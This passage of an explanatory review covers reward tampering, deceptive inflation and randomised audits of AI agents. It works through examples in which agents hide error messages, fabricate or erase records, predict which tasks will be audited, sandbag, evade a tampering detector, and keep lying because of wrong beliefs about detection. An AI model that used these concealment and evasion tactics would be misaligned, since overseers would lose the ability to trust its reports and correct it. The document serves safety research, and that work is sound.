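- in at least one state that the designers have made safe from corruption, or
- in more than 2q states.

More than 2q reports are enough because at most q can be wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. If every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can always get from any state to any other, it can learn the whole intended reward function in a finite expected time. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected intended reward then falls to zero in the long run.

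In the three-room example with one corrupt room, q is 1, so three reports on each room are enough. If the robot hears in the kitchen and in the hall that the shower is worth 0, but hears in the shower that it is worth 1, the robot can conclude that the true value is 0.

The majority vote relies on the assumption that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. An overseer with a mistaken opinion of the shower would give the same wrong answer in every room, so all three reports would agree. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors probably need a different analysis. They also doubt that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning meets the conditions, since an agent that learns by watching a person mostly gets information about states close to its own. In one of their examples, the agent misperceives the person's action in a single state, concludes that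 the person wants to be in that state, and stays there.

### Choosing at random among good options

If richer feedback is unavailable, an agent can protect itself by maximising observed reward less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. Their agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

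Suppose that at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and that for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more. The list then contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states. In the worst case q of them are worth nothing, so the agent's expected intended reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

Raising δ makes the honest states on the list better but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt state a likelier pick. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), for which the regret per step is at most

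1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97, at least 32 states qualify, and the regret is at most 0.06. With one in 25, the threshold is 0.8 and the bound rises to 0.36.

Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilising agent on a grid of 25 tiles, where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and each goal tile was worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, an ordinary Q-learning agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward but 0.01 in intended reward. The quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77 in intended reward, but its results varied widely between runs because a run that picks the corrupt tile earns almost no intended reward. With one goal tile, the best of three thresholds gave an intended reward of only 0.38.

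The method therefore works best when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones and score nearly as well. Everitt and colleagues think this may be true of a well-known boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets but scored only about 20% more than it would have by winning the race. The method is less promising for false reports, because an agent that can make one on every task may have as many dishonest options as honest ones, and choosing at random would often produce a lie.

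### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns decoupled feedback into a training method for neural networks. As in MONA, the agent maximises the overseer's approval for its current action alone, so it has no reason to set up future opportunities to tamper. But it can still gain from tampering immediately.

One solution is for the agent to ask before it acts. A tampering action then can't affect its own score, because the overseer has already given it. But the agent would have to wait for the overseer at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by asking about a different action from the one the agent takes:

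1. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, an action a to take and an action k to ask about.
2. It takes action a, which may interfere with the feedback.
3. It receives a possibly corrupted approval score d̃ for action k.
4. It changes its policy parameters θ by α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the step size. The higher the score, the more this raises the probability of k.

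Using the same action for a and k would turn this back into ordinary training on approval.

Suppose the overseer gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action scored | Average score, ordinary approval | Average score, decoupled approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
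| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering by 9 points. Decoupled training favours work by 1 point, the same margin as if tampering were impossible. The agent still tampers half the time at this stage, but the tampering raises the scores of both actions equally. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption. The overseer does not have to recognise tampering, as long as it scores tampering no higher than it deserves as a way of doing the task.

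The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount, whichever action the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the agent asks about those same actions. If tampering adds 10 only to the score for tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p, the score for tampering averages 10p and the score for work averages 1. The update favours tampering once p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works as long as such actions are rare enough, but they leave this to future work.

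A convincing false report can be self-aggrandising in this sense. An overseer who believes a false report that all the tests pass will approve of reporting that they pass and disapprove of reporting that they fail. Decoupling would protect against such lies only while the agent rarely tells them.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulation platform that Kumar and colleagues built to study feedback an agent can influence. Most simulated environments send the reward to the agent through a channel it cannot affect. REALab stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

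In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the value written. A network they had trained beforehand on secure rewards served as the overseer and scored actions without penalising tampering.

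| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards read from blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

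The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent in the last row had no incentive to move the blocks, because its rewards did not depend on them, so its 6% serves as a baseline. Decoupled approval with policy gradients (which adjust the policy directly, as in the steps above) matched this baseline.

Most of the improvement came from the short horizon rather than decoupling. An agent trained on ordinary approval gathered apples as intended until its route took it close to a block, which it then picked up and carried around. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. In a separate test, Uesato and colleagues penalised an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector suspected tampering. The agent learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

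These are averages over two training runs in a simple world, with an overseer that was almost always right about which action was best. A human overseer would have to judge actions the agent never took, without seeing their results. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score. The experiment does show that a neural network can learn a task from feedback it can corrupt.

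### An honest overseer who misses something

The overseer's scores in REALab are accurate until the agent moves a block. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the feedback arrives intact but the overseer did not see everything.

Lang and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences. An overseer compares pairs of the agent's runs, and a model learns to infer each run's return from those choices. The agent then trains to maximise the predicted return. The standard method assumes that the overseer knows what happened in each run. In Lang and colleagues' version, the overseer sees only observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Training therefore rewards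 the agent for how good its runs look to the overseer.

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1 and can then try installing CUDA, a package for running programs on the graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages while installing CUDA. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. The overseer dislikes hidden failures, so they subtract an extra 1.

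Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and an overseer who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. To this overseer, a silent log looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 5 − 1) = −2, while a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. The table also gives the values for an installation that succeeds only 10% of the time and an overseer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent hid a failure.

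| Plan after installing the drivers | Real value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | Real value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, training selects the plan that hides errors, although normal logging is better. A more suspicious overseer would correct this. When the overseer's suspicion reaches 5/6, or about 83%, a silent log looks as bad as a visible failure, and above that level the agent does better by logging normally. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated overseer, the agent's behaviour changed at the predicted level.

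In the second case, the best plan is to stop, but a suspicious overseer takes an empty log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs everything to show that it is hiding nothing.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe the two failures in general by comparing a run's actual return G with G_obs, the return the overseer expects after seeing the observations. The overestimation error is max(G_obs − G, 0), and the underestimation error is max(G − G_obs, 0). For a policy π, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these two errors, and J(π) and J_obs(π) are the averages of G and G_obs.

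A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the overseer overestimates it more (higher E⁺) and it looks better (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if the overseer underestimates it less (lower E⁻) but the actual result is worse (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

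Their theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. Suppose some policy π is optimal for apparent return but not for actual return, and another policy π* is optimal for actual return but not for apparent return. Then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The reason is that

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The policy π looks better than π* but is worse, so the left side is larger for π. The right side must be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. In the first case above, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. In the second, the needless installation lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and reduces the actual return by 3.5.

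*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality. An inferior policy can rank first only if it gains at least as much from the overseer's errors as it loses in actual return. Hiding errors meets this condition because it gains 1.5 and loses 0.5.

The same policy may be optimal for both apparent and actual return, so the theorem does not imply that a partial view always leads to deception. Missing log lines are also only part of the problem, because in practice overseers have to guess what the agent tends to do. Lang and colleagues show that the two returns would be equal for an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy. If the agent always hid errors and never stopped early, such an overseer would read every silent log as a failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors.

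### Modelling what the overseer believes

If designers know what an overseer believed, they can treat the feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the overseer thought they saw. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching on video sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Designers who knew this could stop rewarding the hovering and conclude that people value grasping.

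Lang and colleagues work out how much can be learned about the return function given unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the overseer's beliefs. Two return functions produce identical feedback if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the overseer's beliefs after every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the overseer thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only their average value, 11. A return function that assigns 1 to success with normal logging and 21 to success with suppressed messages therefore fits the feedback as well as one that assigns 11 to both. With the 1 and 21 values, hiding errors has an expected return of 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8, while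 normal logging has an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. The agent would hide errors even though the learner modelled the overseer perfectly.

Across four test cases, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the overseer's beliefs into account found it in three. The exception was the CUDA example with 50% success. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because that case was still ambiguous, like the failed one. The other two came from a similar installation task without any ambiguity. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

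Specifying the overseer's beliefs is a serious practical obstacle, since nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of computer states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether the code is correct. The overseer's belief is then a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, and the ambiguity disappears if these beliefs vary enough across observations. If the overseer always believes code is exactly as readable as it is correct, the learner can infer only the combined value of the two features. It then does not know how to score readable but incorrect code, which the agent may be able to write.

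Lang and Forré also show that the designers' model need not match the overseer's features exactly. A richer model is enough if it can represent all the same returns and feedback and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but leave the experiments to others. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks in free text, and instead use a monitor whose verified findings reduce the agent's reward.

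An overseer can lack information about more than the agent's actions. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with simulated hindsight, points out that Lang and colleagues count only what the user gains during the interaction. A user may see everything an assistant does and still mispredict how its advice will turn out. Modeling the user's beliefs about the present would not correct that error.

Designers can also give the overseer more information. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many low-effort evaluations with a few that take more effort but use full information, or letting the overseer question the agent, which requires truthful answers. They assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they do not consider agents that tell the overseer directly how things went.

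### When a misleading policy counts as deceptive

Deceptive inflation depends on the overseer's errors and not on anything the agent believes or intends. Lang and colleagues contrast this with work by Ward and colleagues (2023), who define deception for structural causal games, which are causal diagrams with several agents, and make intention part of the definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets out a definition of this kind. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if

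1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

All three conditions concern behaviour, so they can be applied without access to an agent's inner workings. In the paper's example, a defender may be strong or weak, and an attacker wants to attack only if the defender retreats. A weak defender stands its ground, and the attacker stays away. To test for intention, suppose the attacker would stay away whatever the defender did. The weak defender would then have retreated, so it stood its ground to prevent an attack.

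The two definitions often agree, but each can apply without the other. Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests pass, wrongly believing it. The third condition fails, so the agent has not deceived anyone. Its policy could still count as deceptive inflation if such mistakes make the overseer overestimate its work and rate it more highly than the reference policy. An agent might also deliberately do badly on a test so that its overseer underestimates its ability. That can meet all three conditions, but it is not deceptive inflation if the work looks worse as a result.

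They also treat uncertainty differently. In the CUDA example, the overseer considers a hidden failure and an early stop equally likely, so it is debatable whether the overseer holds a false belief. The overestimation error still applies, because it measures how far the overseer's expectation is from the actual return. The agent decides to suppress errors before it knows whether the installation will fail, but it still meets the third condition, which requires only that the agent not believe the proposition.

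A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), takes a position in between. It counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This definition avoids attributing intention to the sender, but the false belief must cause the sender's gain. The survey distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces nonsense or misstates its source material because it isn't capable of doing better.

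The definition based on the overseer's errors is more useful for predicting what training will reinforce, because training reinforces an honest mistake that earns approval just as it reinforces a lie. The definition based on intention is more useful for predicting what the agent will do when circumstances change. An agent that made a false report by mistake should stop making it once it learns the truth, but one that meant to mislead has no reason to stop unless the report no longer works.

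## Audits that make honesty pay

An overseer who sees only part of an agent's work can closely examine a random sample of it. An agent considering a false report then has to weigh the gain against the chance of an audit. Economists have studied the same choice in lawbreakers since the 1960s. Some economists now argue that overseers of AI agents have an advantage over courts, because whoever writes an agent's objective also decides how much weight the agent gives a penalty.

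### Large fines and rare inspections

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time. A government can deter offences by convicting more offenders or punishing them more severely. Convictions are expensive. The United States spent more than $3 billion on police and courts in 1965, including about $2,000 per arrest for seven major felonies. But a fine costs society almost nothing, since someone else receives what the offender pays.

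For an offender who is neutral about risk, a 10% rise in the chance of conviction has the same effect as a 10% rise in the punishment. People with court experience commonly held that the chance of conviction matters more. In Becker's theory, this is true only of offenders who like risk, while those who dislike it respond more to the size of the punishment. A standard reinforcement learner is neutral about risk, so an overseer can halve the inspections and keep the same deterrent effect by doubling the fine.

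In the earlier example, an undetected false report was worth 0.35 more than honest work, and the break-even detection probability was 0.35 / (1 + φ), where φ is the fine. If every audit reveals the truth, the detection probability is the share of reports the overseer audits. A fine of 34 times the reward for a task therefore cuts the share the overseer has to audit from 35% to 1%.

Such fines are hard to impose on people, who cannot pay more than they own and want compensation for bearing risk. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 2% of the honest workers they audit. With a 1% audit rate and a fine of 34, an honest worker is fined about once in 5,000 reports, an average of 0.007 per report. A risk-neutral agent would accept that risk in exchange for 0.007 per report, but most people would want much more.

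Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, argue that these limits largely disappear when the overseer writes the agent's training objective. They find that rare audits make authorised behaviour a best response for every type of agent if

- the evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it,
- the agent cannot learn before it acts whether the overseer will audit it, and
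- the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

The third condition is, in theory, the easiest for an overseer to meet. But Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty does not necessarily change how an agent ranks its actions. If the training procedure caps large negative rewards, for example, a penalty of 34 may have no more effect than a penalty of 1.

### Agents that cover their tracks

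Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) argued that the theory of law enforcement had largely ignored what offenders do to escape detection, although in practice this is half of the problem. Gans and Holden make such concealment central to their model. Their agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and how much to conceal the unauthorised one. It might rewrite its command history, carry out a step where the system keeps fewer logs, or present a record of actions it did not take.

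Suppose the agent in the false-report example can tell a plain lie, edit its command history, or fabricate a complete record of its work. More thorough concealment takes more effort but leaves less for an auditor to find.

| Concealment | Cost | Net gain over honest work | Chance that an audit exposes the lie | Gain divided by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.35 | 100% | 0.35 |
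| Edit the command history | 0.10 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Fabricate the whole record | 0.25 | 0.10 | 10% | 1.00 |

Let g(x) be the net gain at concealment level x, s(x) the chance that an audit exposes the lie, and F everything the agent loses if it does (here the reward of 1 plus the fine). Audits at rate a deter the lie if a × s(x) × F is at least g(x). To deter every level of concealment, the audit rate must therefore be at least

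a* = maxₓ [g(x) / s(x)] / F.

Gans and Holden call the maximum in this formula the deterrence threshold. In the table it is 1.00, which comes from the fabricated record even though that option has the smallest net gain. Without a fine, F is 1 and the overseer would have to audit every report. With a fine of 99, F is 100 and auditing 1% of reports is enough.

If audits are too rare to deter an agent, making them more frequent can lead it to conceal more. Suppose there is no fine, and 500 reports come from agents that can conceal lies in these ways and another 500 from agents that can only tell plain lies.

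| Reports audited | Agents that can conceal | Agents that cannot | Lies told | Lies caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Plain lie | Plain lie | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30% | Edit the history | Plain lie | 1,000 | 225 |
| 50% | Fabricate the record | Honest work | 500 | 25 |

When the audit rate rises from 30% to 50%, the number of lies halves, but the number of lies caught falls by almost 90%. An overseer that counted only the lies it caught would think the problem had nearly disappeared. The agents that still lie face a 5% chance of detection, down from 15%, even though audits are more frequent.

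Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing increases concealment by agents that continue to violate, and they give a condition under which those agents become less likely to be detected. The first result has precedents in research on crime, including Sanchirico's. Gans and Holden also cite a 2008 model by Langlais in which harsher policies lead to more crimes and fewer arrests. Stronger auditing can also increase harm to outsiders, because concealment may itself do damage. In Gans and Holden's model, an agent conceals because it expects an audit, but Hochberg argues that penalties during training can also select for concealment.

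### Evidence the agent can erase

Suppose the agent gains a fourth option, which is to lie and then delete all evidence of the lie. Deleting the evidence reduces its net gain by 0.30, to 0.05, but an audit then has no chance of exposing the lie. The ratio of gain to chance of exposure is infinite, so no fine or audit rate can deter the lie.

The overseer must then change something else to deter the agent. In the example, erasing evidence no longer benefits the agent once doing so subtracts more than 0.35 from its payoff. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, suggests keeping logs where the agent has no permission to change them. Gans and Holden point out that concealment may not reduce the agent's payoff at all if it uses the provider's resources. Deleting a log can take a lot of computation, but this deters the agent only if its objective penalizes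 using computation.

The overseer can also reduce the gain from lying by giving credit for honestly admitting failure. In the example, honest work fails 10% of the time, so a credit of 0.6 for admitting failure raises the value of honest work from 0.60 to 0.66. Lying and erasing the evidence is worth 1 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.65, so honesty becomes the better choice. The other three ratios also fall, and the deterrence threshold drops from infinity to 0.40.

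This remedy may work for some agents and not others. An agent whose honest work succeeds half the time would get 0.50 from trying and 0.60 from giving up immediately, but 0.65 from lying and erasing the evidence. If the overseer raises the credit above about 0.67, even the more skilled agent does better by giving up immediately and claiming that it failed. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse this kind of pretence, called sandbagging, when the overseer knows neither the agent's preferences nor its abilities. Their framework relies on agents being able to hide abilities they have but not demonstrate abilities they lack.

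Li and colleagues also ask when penalties make honesty the agent's best response. They model a game between the agent and a monitor that sees everything the agent did, with a verifier that checks the monitor's findings. The monitor earns c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c otherwise. With a perfect verifier, the agent is honest in every equilibrium if the expected penalty for deceiving exceeds what the agent gains from the overseer's errors. In the earlier example of installing software with or without error messages, hiding errors gained the agent 1.5 in this way and concealed a failure in half of the runs. A penalty above 3 for each exposed failure would therefore satisfy the condition.

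The result holds even if the verifier makes small errors. On a simulated shopping site, training on this game improved deception-free task success by 39.8% over the strongest baseline. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. More importantly, the game assumes a complete record of the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't cover agents that can erase part of that record.

### Audits the agent can see coming

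Large fines also fail if the agent can find out in advance which tasks the overseer will audit. Suppose it can learn this at a cost of r. It then works honestly when it expects an audit and lies when it doesn't, which gains (1 − a) × 0.35 − r compared with always working honestly. This plan is unprofitable only if

a ≥ 1 − r / 0.35.

If finding out costs 0.07, the overseer has to audit at least 80% of tasks. The fine does not appear in the formula, because an agent that knows which tasks will be audited is honest on those and never pays it. Gans and Holden prove that a minimum audit rate of this kind exists and that larger penalties cannot reduce it. They conclude that rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to agents that investigate the audit system. If the overseer audits only 1% of tasks, an agent that knows which ones can lie safely on the other 99%.

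An overseer can avoid this by choosing which tasks to audit after the agent has finished them. According to Gans and Holden, the timing of that choice and the size of the penalty were the two conditions that failed when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into outside systems in July 2026.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers an overseer who cannot punish the agent. The overseer runs the agent on simulated tasks and keeps it from knowing whether any given task is real, which makes it possible to screen out a misaligned agent during testing. Here too, oversight works only if the agent can't tell when it is safe to misbehave.

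The overseer can also choose at random which evaluator scores the work. Suppose there are two equally likely evaluators, and honest work scores 0.6 under either. An exploit scores 1 under the first but only 0.3 under the second, which detects it. The exploit averages 0.65, so a risk-neutral agent uses it. An agent prefers honest work if it gives the worse outcome a weight of more than about 57%, instead of its actual probability of 50%. The overseer can build this caution into the agent's objective, since the overseer writes it.

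Caution has no effect if the exploit scores at least 0.6 even under the second evaluator, because the exploit is then no worse than honest work whichever evaluator the overseer draws. Gans and Holden prove that some finite degree of caution deters an exploit exactly when the exploit, after a deduction for concealing it, scores below honest work under the evaluator that would expose it. If an agent still uses the exploit, more caution can also lead the agent to conceal it more.

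Two options can also get the same average score when only one of them does the task. For example, both would average 0.6 if the second evaluator gave the exploit 0.2.

### Tasks with no honest solution

When nobody can solve a task by authorised means, the honest course is to stop and say so. Gans and Holden show that if stopping earns no reward and the only penalty for being caught is losing the reward, an unauthorised attempt with no other downside is never worse for the agent than stopping, and is strictly better unless detection is certain.

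| | The overseer does not detect a violation | The overseer detects any violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Violate, no fine | 1 | 0 |
| Violate, fine of 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stop, with a credit of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without a fine or a credit, the violation dominates stopping in the strict sense, as long as it might go undetected. The false report in the earlier example did not dominate giving up, because producing it lowered the agent's payoff by 0.05. The violation here has no such effect, and more frequent audits won't change the agent's choice as long as they sometimes miss it.

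A fine or a credit makes the detection probability matter again. With a fine φ and a credit c, stopping is better when

d > (1 − c) / (1 + φ).

With a credit of 0.2 alone, the detection probability must exceed 80%. With a fine of 1 alone it must exceed 50%, and with both it must exceed 40%. Gans and Holden cite a 2009 result by Nussim and Tabbach that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and efforts to avoid detection. Credit for stopping therefore has an advantage over more frequent audits, which can increase concealment, but the overseer may end up rewarding agents for giving up on tasks they could have solved.

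An agent that has already broken a rule may believe that it has forfeited its reward and has nothing more to lose. The overseer could offer it a reduced fine for disclosing the violation. Suppose the violation gained the agent 0.35 and staying silent carries an expected penalty of 0.20. The reduced fine must be below 0.20 to encourage disclosure, but a fine that low would let an agent come out ahead by breaking the rule and immediately confessing. Preventing this requires a fine of at least 0.35, so no fine meets both requirements.

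If the overseer raises the expected penalty for continuing after a violation to 0.50, a fine of 0.40 for disclosing the violation achieves both aims. Gans and Holden show that such a penalty can work if its cap is high enough and the agent loses enough by continuing without leaving evidence.

### Wrong beliefs about detection

Gans and Holden assume that the agent knows the odds of an audit. An agent that is wrong about the odds responds to the risk it perceives, and experience may not correct its beliefs. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose model of the world cannot represent every possible level of risk.

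Let V_S be the agent's payoff for undetected deception, V_F its payoff if the overseer catches it, and V_H its payoff for honesty. The break-even detection probability is

p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

If undetected deception yields 100, detected deception yields −100 and honesty yields 10, deception and honesty break even at a detection probability of 90 / 200 = 0.45. If the actual probability is 0.8, deception yields 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60 on average, so honesty is better.

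The agent can only believe detection probabilities within a fixed range. If it deceives, it sees how often the overseer catches it and settles on the value in its range that fits best. If it is honest, it learns nothing about detection, so it can't rule out any value in the range. The table shows the results for three ranges when the actual probability is 0.8.

| Possible beliefs | Belief after repeated deception | Expected payoff of deceiving again | Behaviour that can persist |
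| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | Deception |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | −20 | Honesty, or switching between the two |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | −80 | Honesty |

Xu and colleagues prove that these three patterns hold for any actual probability above the break-even point. An agent whose whole range lies below 0.45 keeps deceiving however often the overseer catches it, while one whose whole range lies above 0.45 is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides, the agent stays honest only while it happens to hold a pessimistic belief. Nothing it sees while being honest contradicts a more optimistic belief, so it may try deception again.

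Xu and colleagues tested the theorem on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 nano. In each of 50 rounds, a model saw the results of the last ten rounds and chose between a safe action and a risky deceptive one, with the payoffs above. The researchers used system prompts to make the models overconfident, pessimistic or conflicted, and varied the actual detection probability from 0 to 1. Overconfident models deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, and pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk of detection. Conflicted models deceived less as the detection probability rose, but often still deceived in some rounds when it was above 0.45.

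The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because the prompts supplied the model's beliefs. A model that keeps deceiving after ten failures in a row may only be following its prompt. The results do not show that ordinary training produces agents with such rigid beliefs. An agent that assigned even a small probability to being caught often could learn from its failures.

Mistakes about risk are easier to explain when audits are rare. An agent that makes 50 false reports under a 1% audit rate has about a 60% chance of never being audited, so most such agents never experience the fine. Becker's trade-off between fines and inspections saves the overseer effort but leaves the agent with little evidence that the fine exists. Telling the agent about the audits would help only if the agent believed the overseer.

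Xu and colleagues describe a similar trap that involves no fines. Suppose users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60%, but an agent wrongly assumes the two rates must add up to 100%. If it starts by flattering users, it sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and never tries it. If it starts with honesty, it sees 80% approval and stays honest. In a related experiment, models often got stuck in flattery when both kinds of answer usually earned a reward.

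Xu and colleagues propose designing the agent's beliefs so that deception never looks worthwhile. This would keep an agent honest even when nobody is watching, but it seems hard to combine with an accurate understanding of the world, since a capable agent could notice that audits are rare. Their claim that behaviour does not depend on the actual risk of detection applies only to the two agents with extreme beliefs. If an agent can believe the risk is on either side of the break-even point, persistent deception becomes an equilibrium when the actual risk falls below that point, so better detection still helps.

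### Small changes near the break-even point

Even an agent with accurate beliefs can change its behaviour abruptly when the detection probability changes slightly. In the original example, without a fine or concealment, honest work is worth 0.60, while a false report is worth 0.61 at a detection probability of 34% and 0.59 at 36%. Between those probabilities, the value of the best option falls by only 0.01, but the optimal policy switches from always lying to never lying.

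In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves a general version of this contrast. If no reward changes by more than δ, the value of acting optimally changes by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, changing rewards by up to 0.01 changes this value by at most 0.1. When two options are nearly equal in value, the change in behaviour has no such limit. Cheating can go from open to hidden after designers patch a reward, and Xu interprets this as a jump in behaviour of this kind.

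An overseer who has slightly overestimated its detection rate may therefore get an agent that always lies. Xu shows that entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, makes behaviour change smoothly with reward. The agent then chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(value / α), where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 0.05, the agent in the example lies 55% of the time at a detection probability of 34% and 45% of the time at 36%. However, it never stops lying completely. Honest work is the better option from 35% upwards, but the overseer has to catch about 58% of lies before the agent lies less than 1% of the time.

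## Penalties that teach concealment

Gans and Holden's agent weighs the chance of an audit, but training can favour concealment even in an agent that never does, because the agent keeps the reward for any violation the monitor misses. Some researchers therefore argue that penalising the violations an imperfect monitor catches will mainly teach the agent to escape detection.

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats such a penalty as a form of selection and compares its effects to the spread of antibiotic resistance. As one precedent, he cites an experiment in which Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

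### Four ways to handle a task

Hochberg's agent chooses among four actions, given the probability w that it assigns to the task being unsolvable by legitimate means. The developer withholds the reward of 1 from any cheating that the monitor detects, which gives these expected payoffs:

- Honest work pays (1 − w)(1 − e), where e is the effort.
- Overt cheating pays 1 − d_O − k, where d_O is its detection probability and k is the cost of cheating.
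- Concealed cheating pays 1 − d_K − k − c, where d_K is its lower detection probability and c is the cost of concealment.
- Reporting that the task cannot be solved pays 0, unless the developer rewards reports.

Suppose the monitor detects 80% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Success earns a reward of 1, from which cheating and concealment each subtract 0.05 and the effort of honest work subtracts 0.3. The expected net reward is then 1 − 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.15 for overt cheating, 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60 for concealed cheating, and 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 for honest work on a task the agent knows it can solve.

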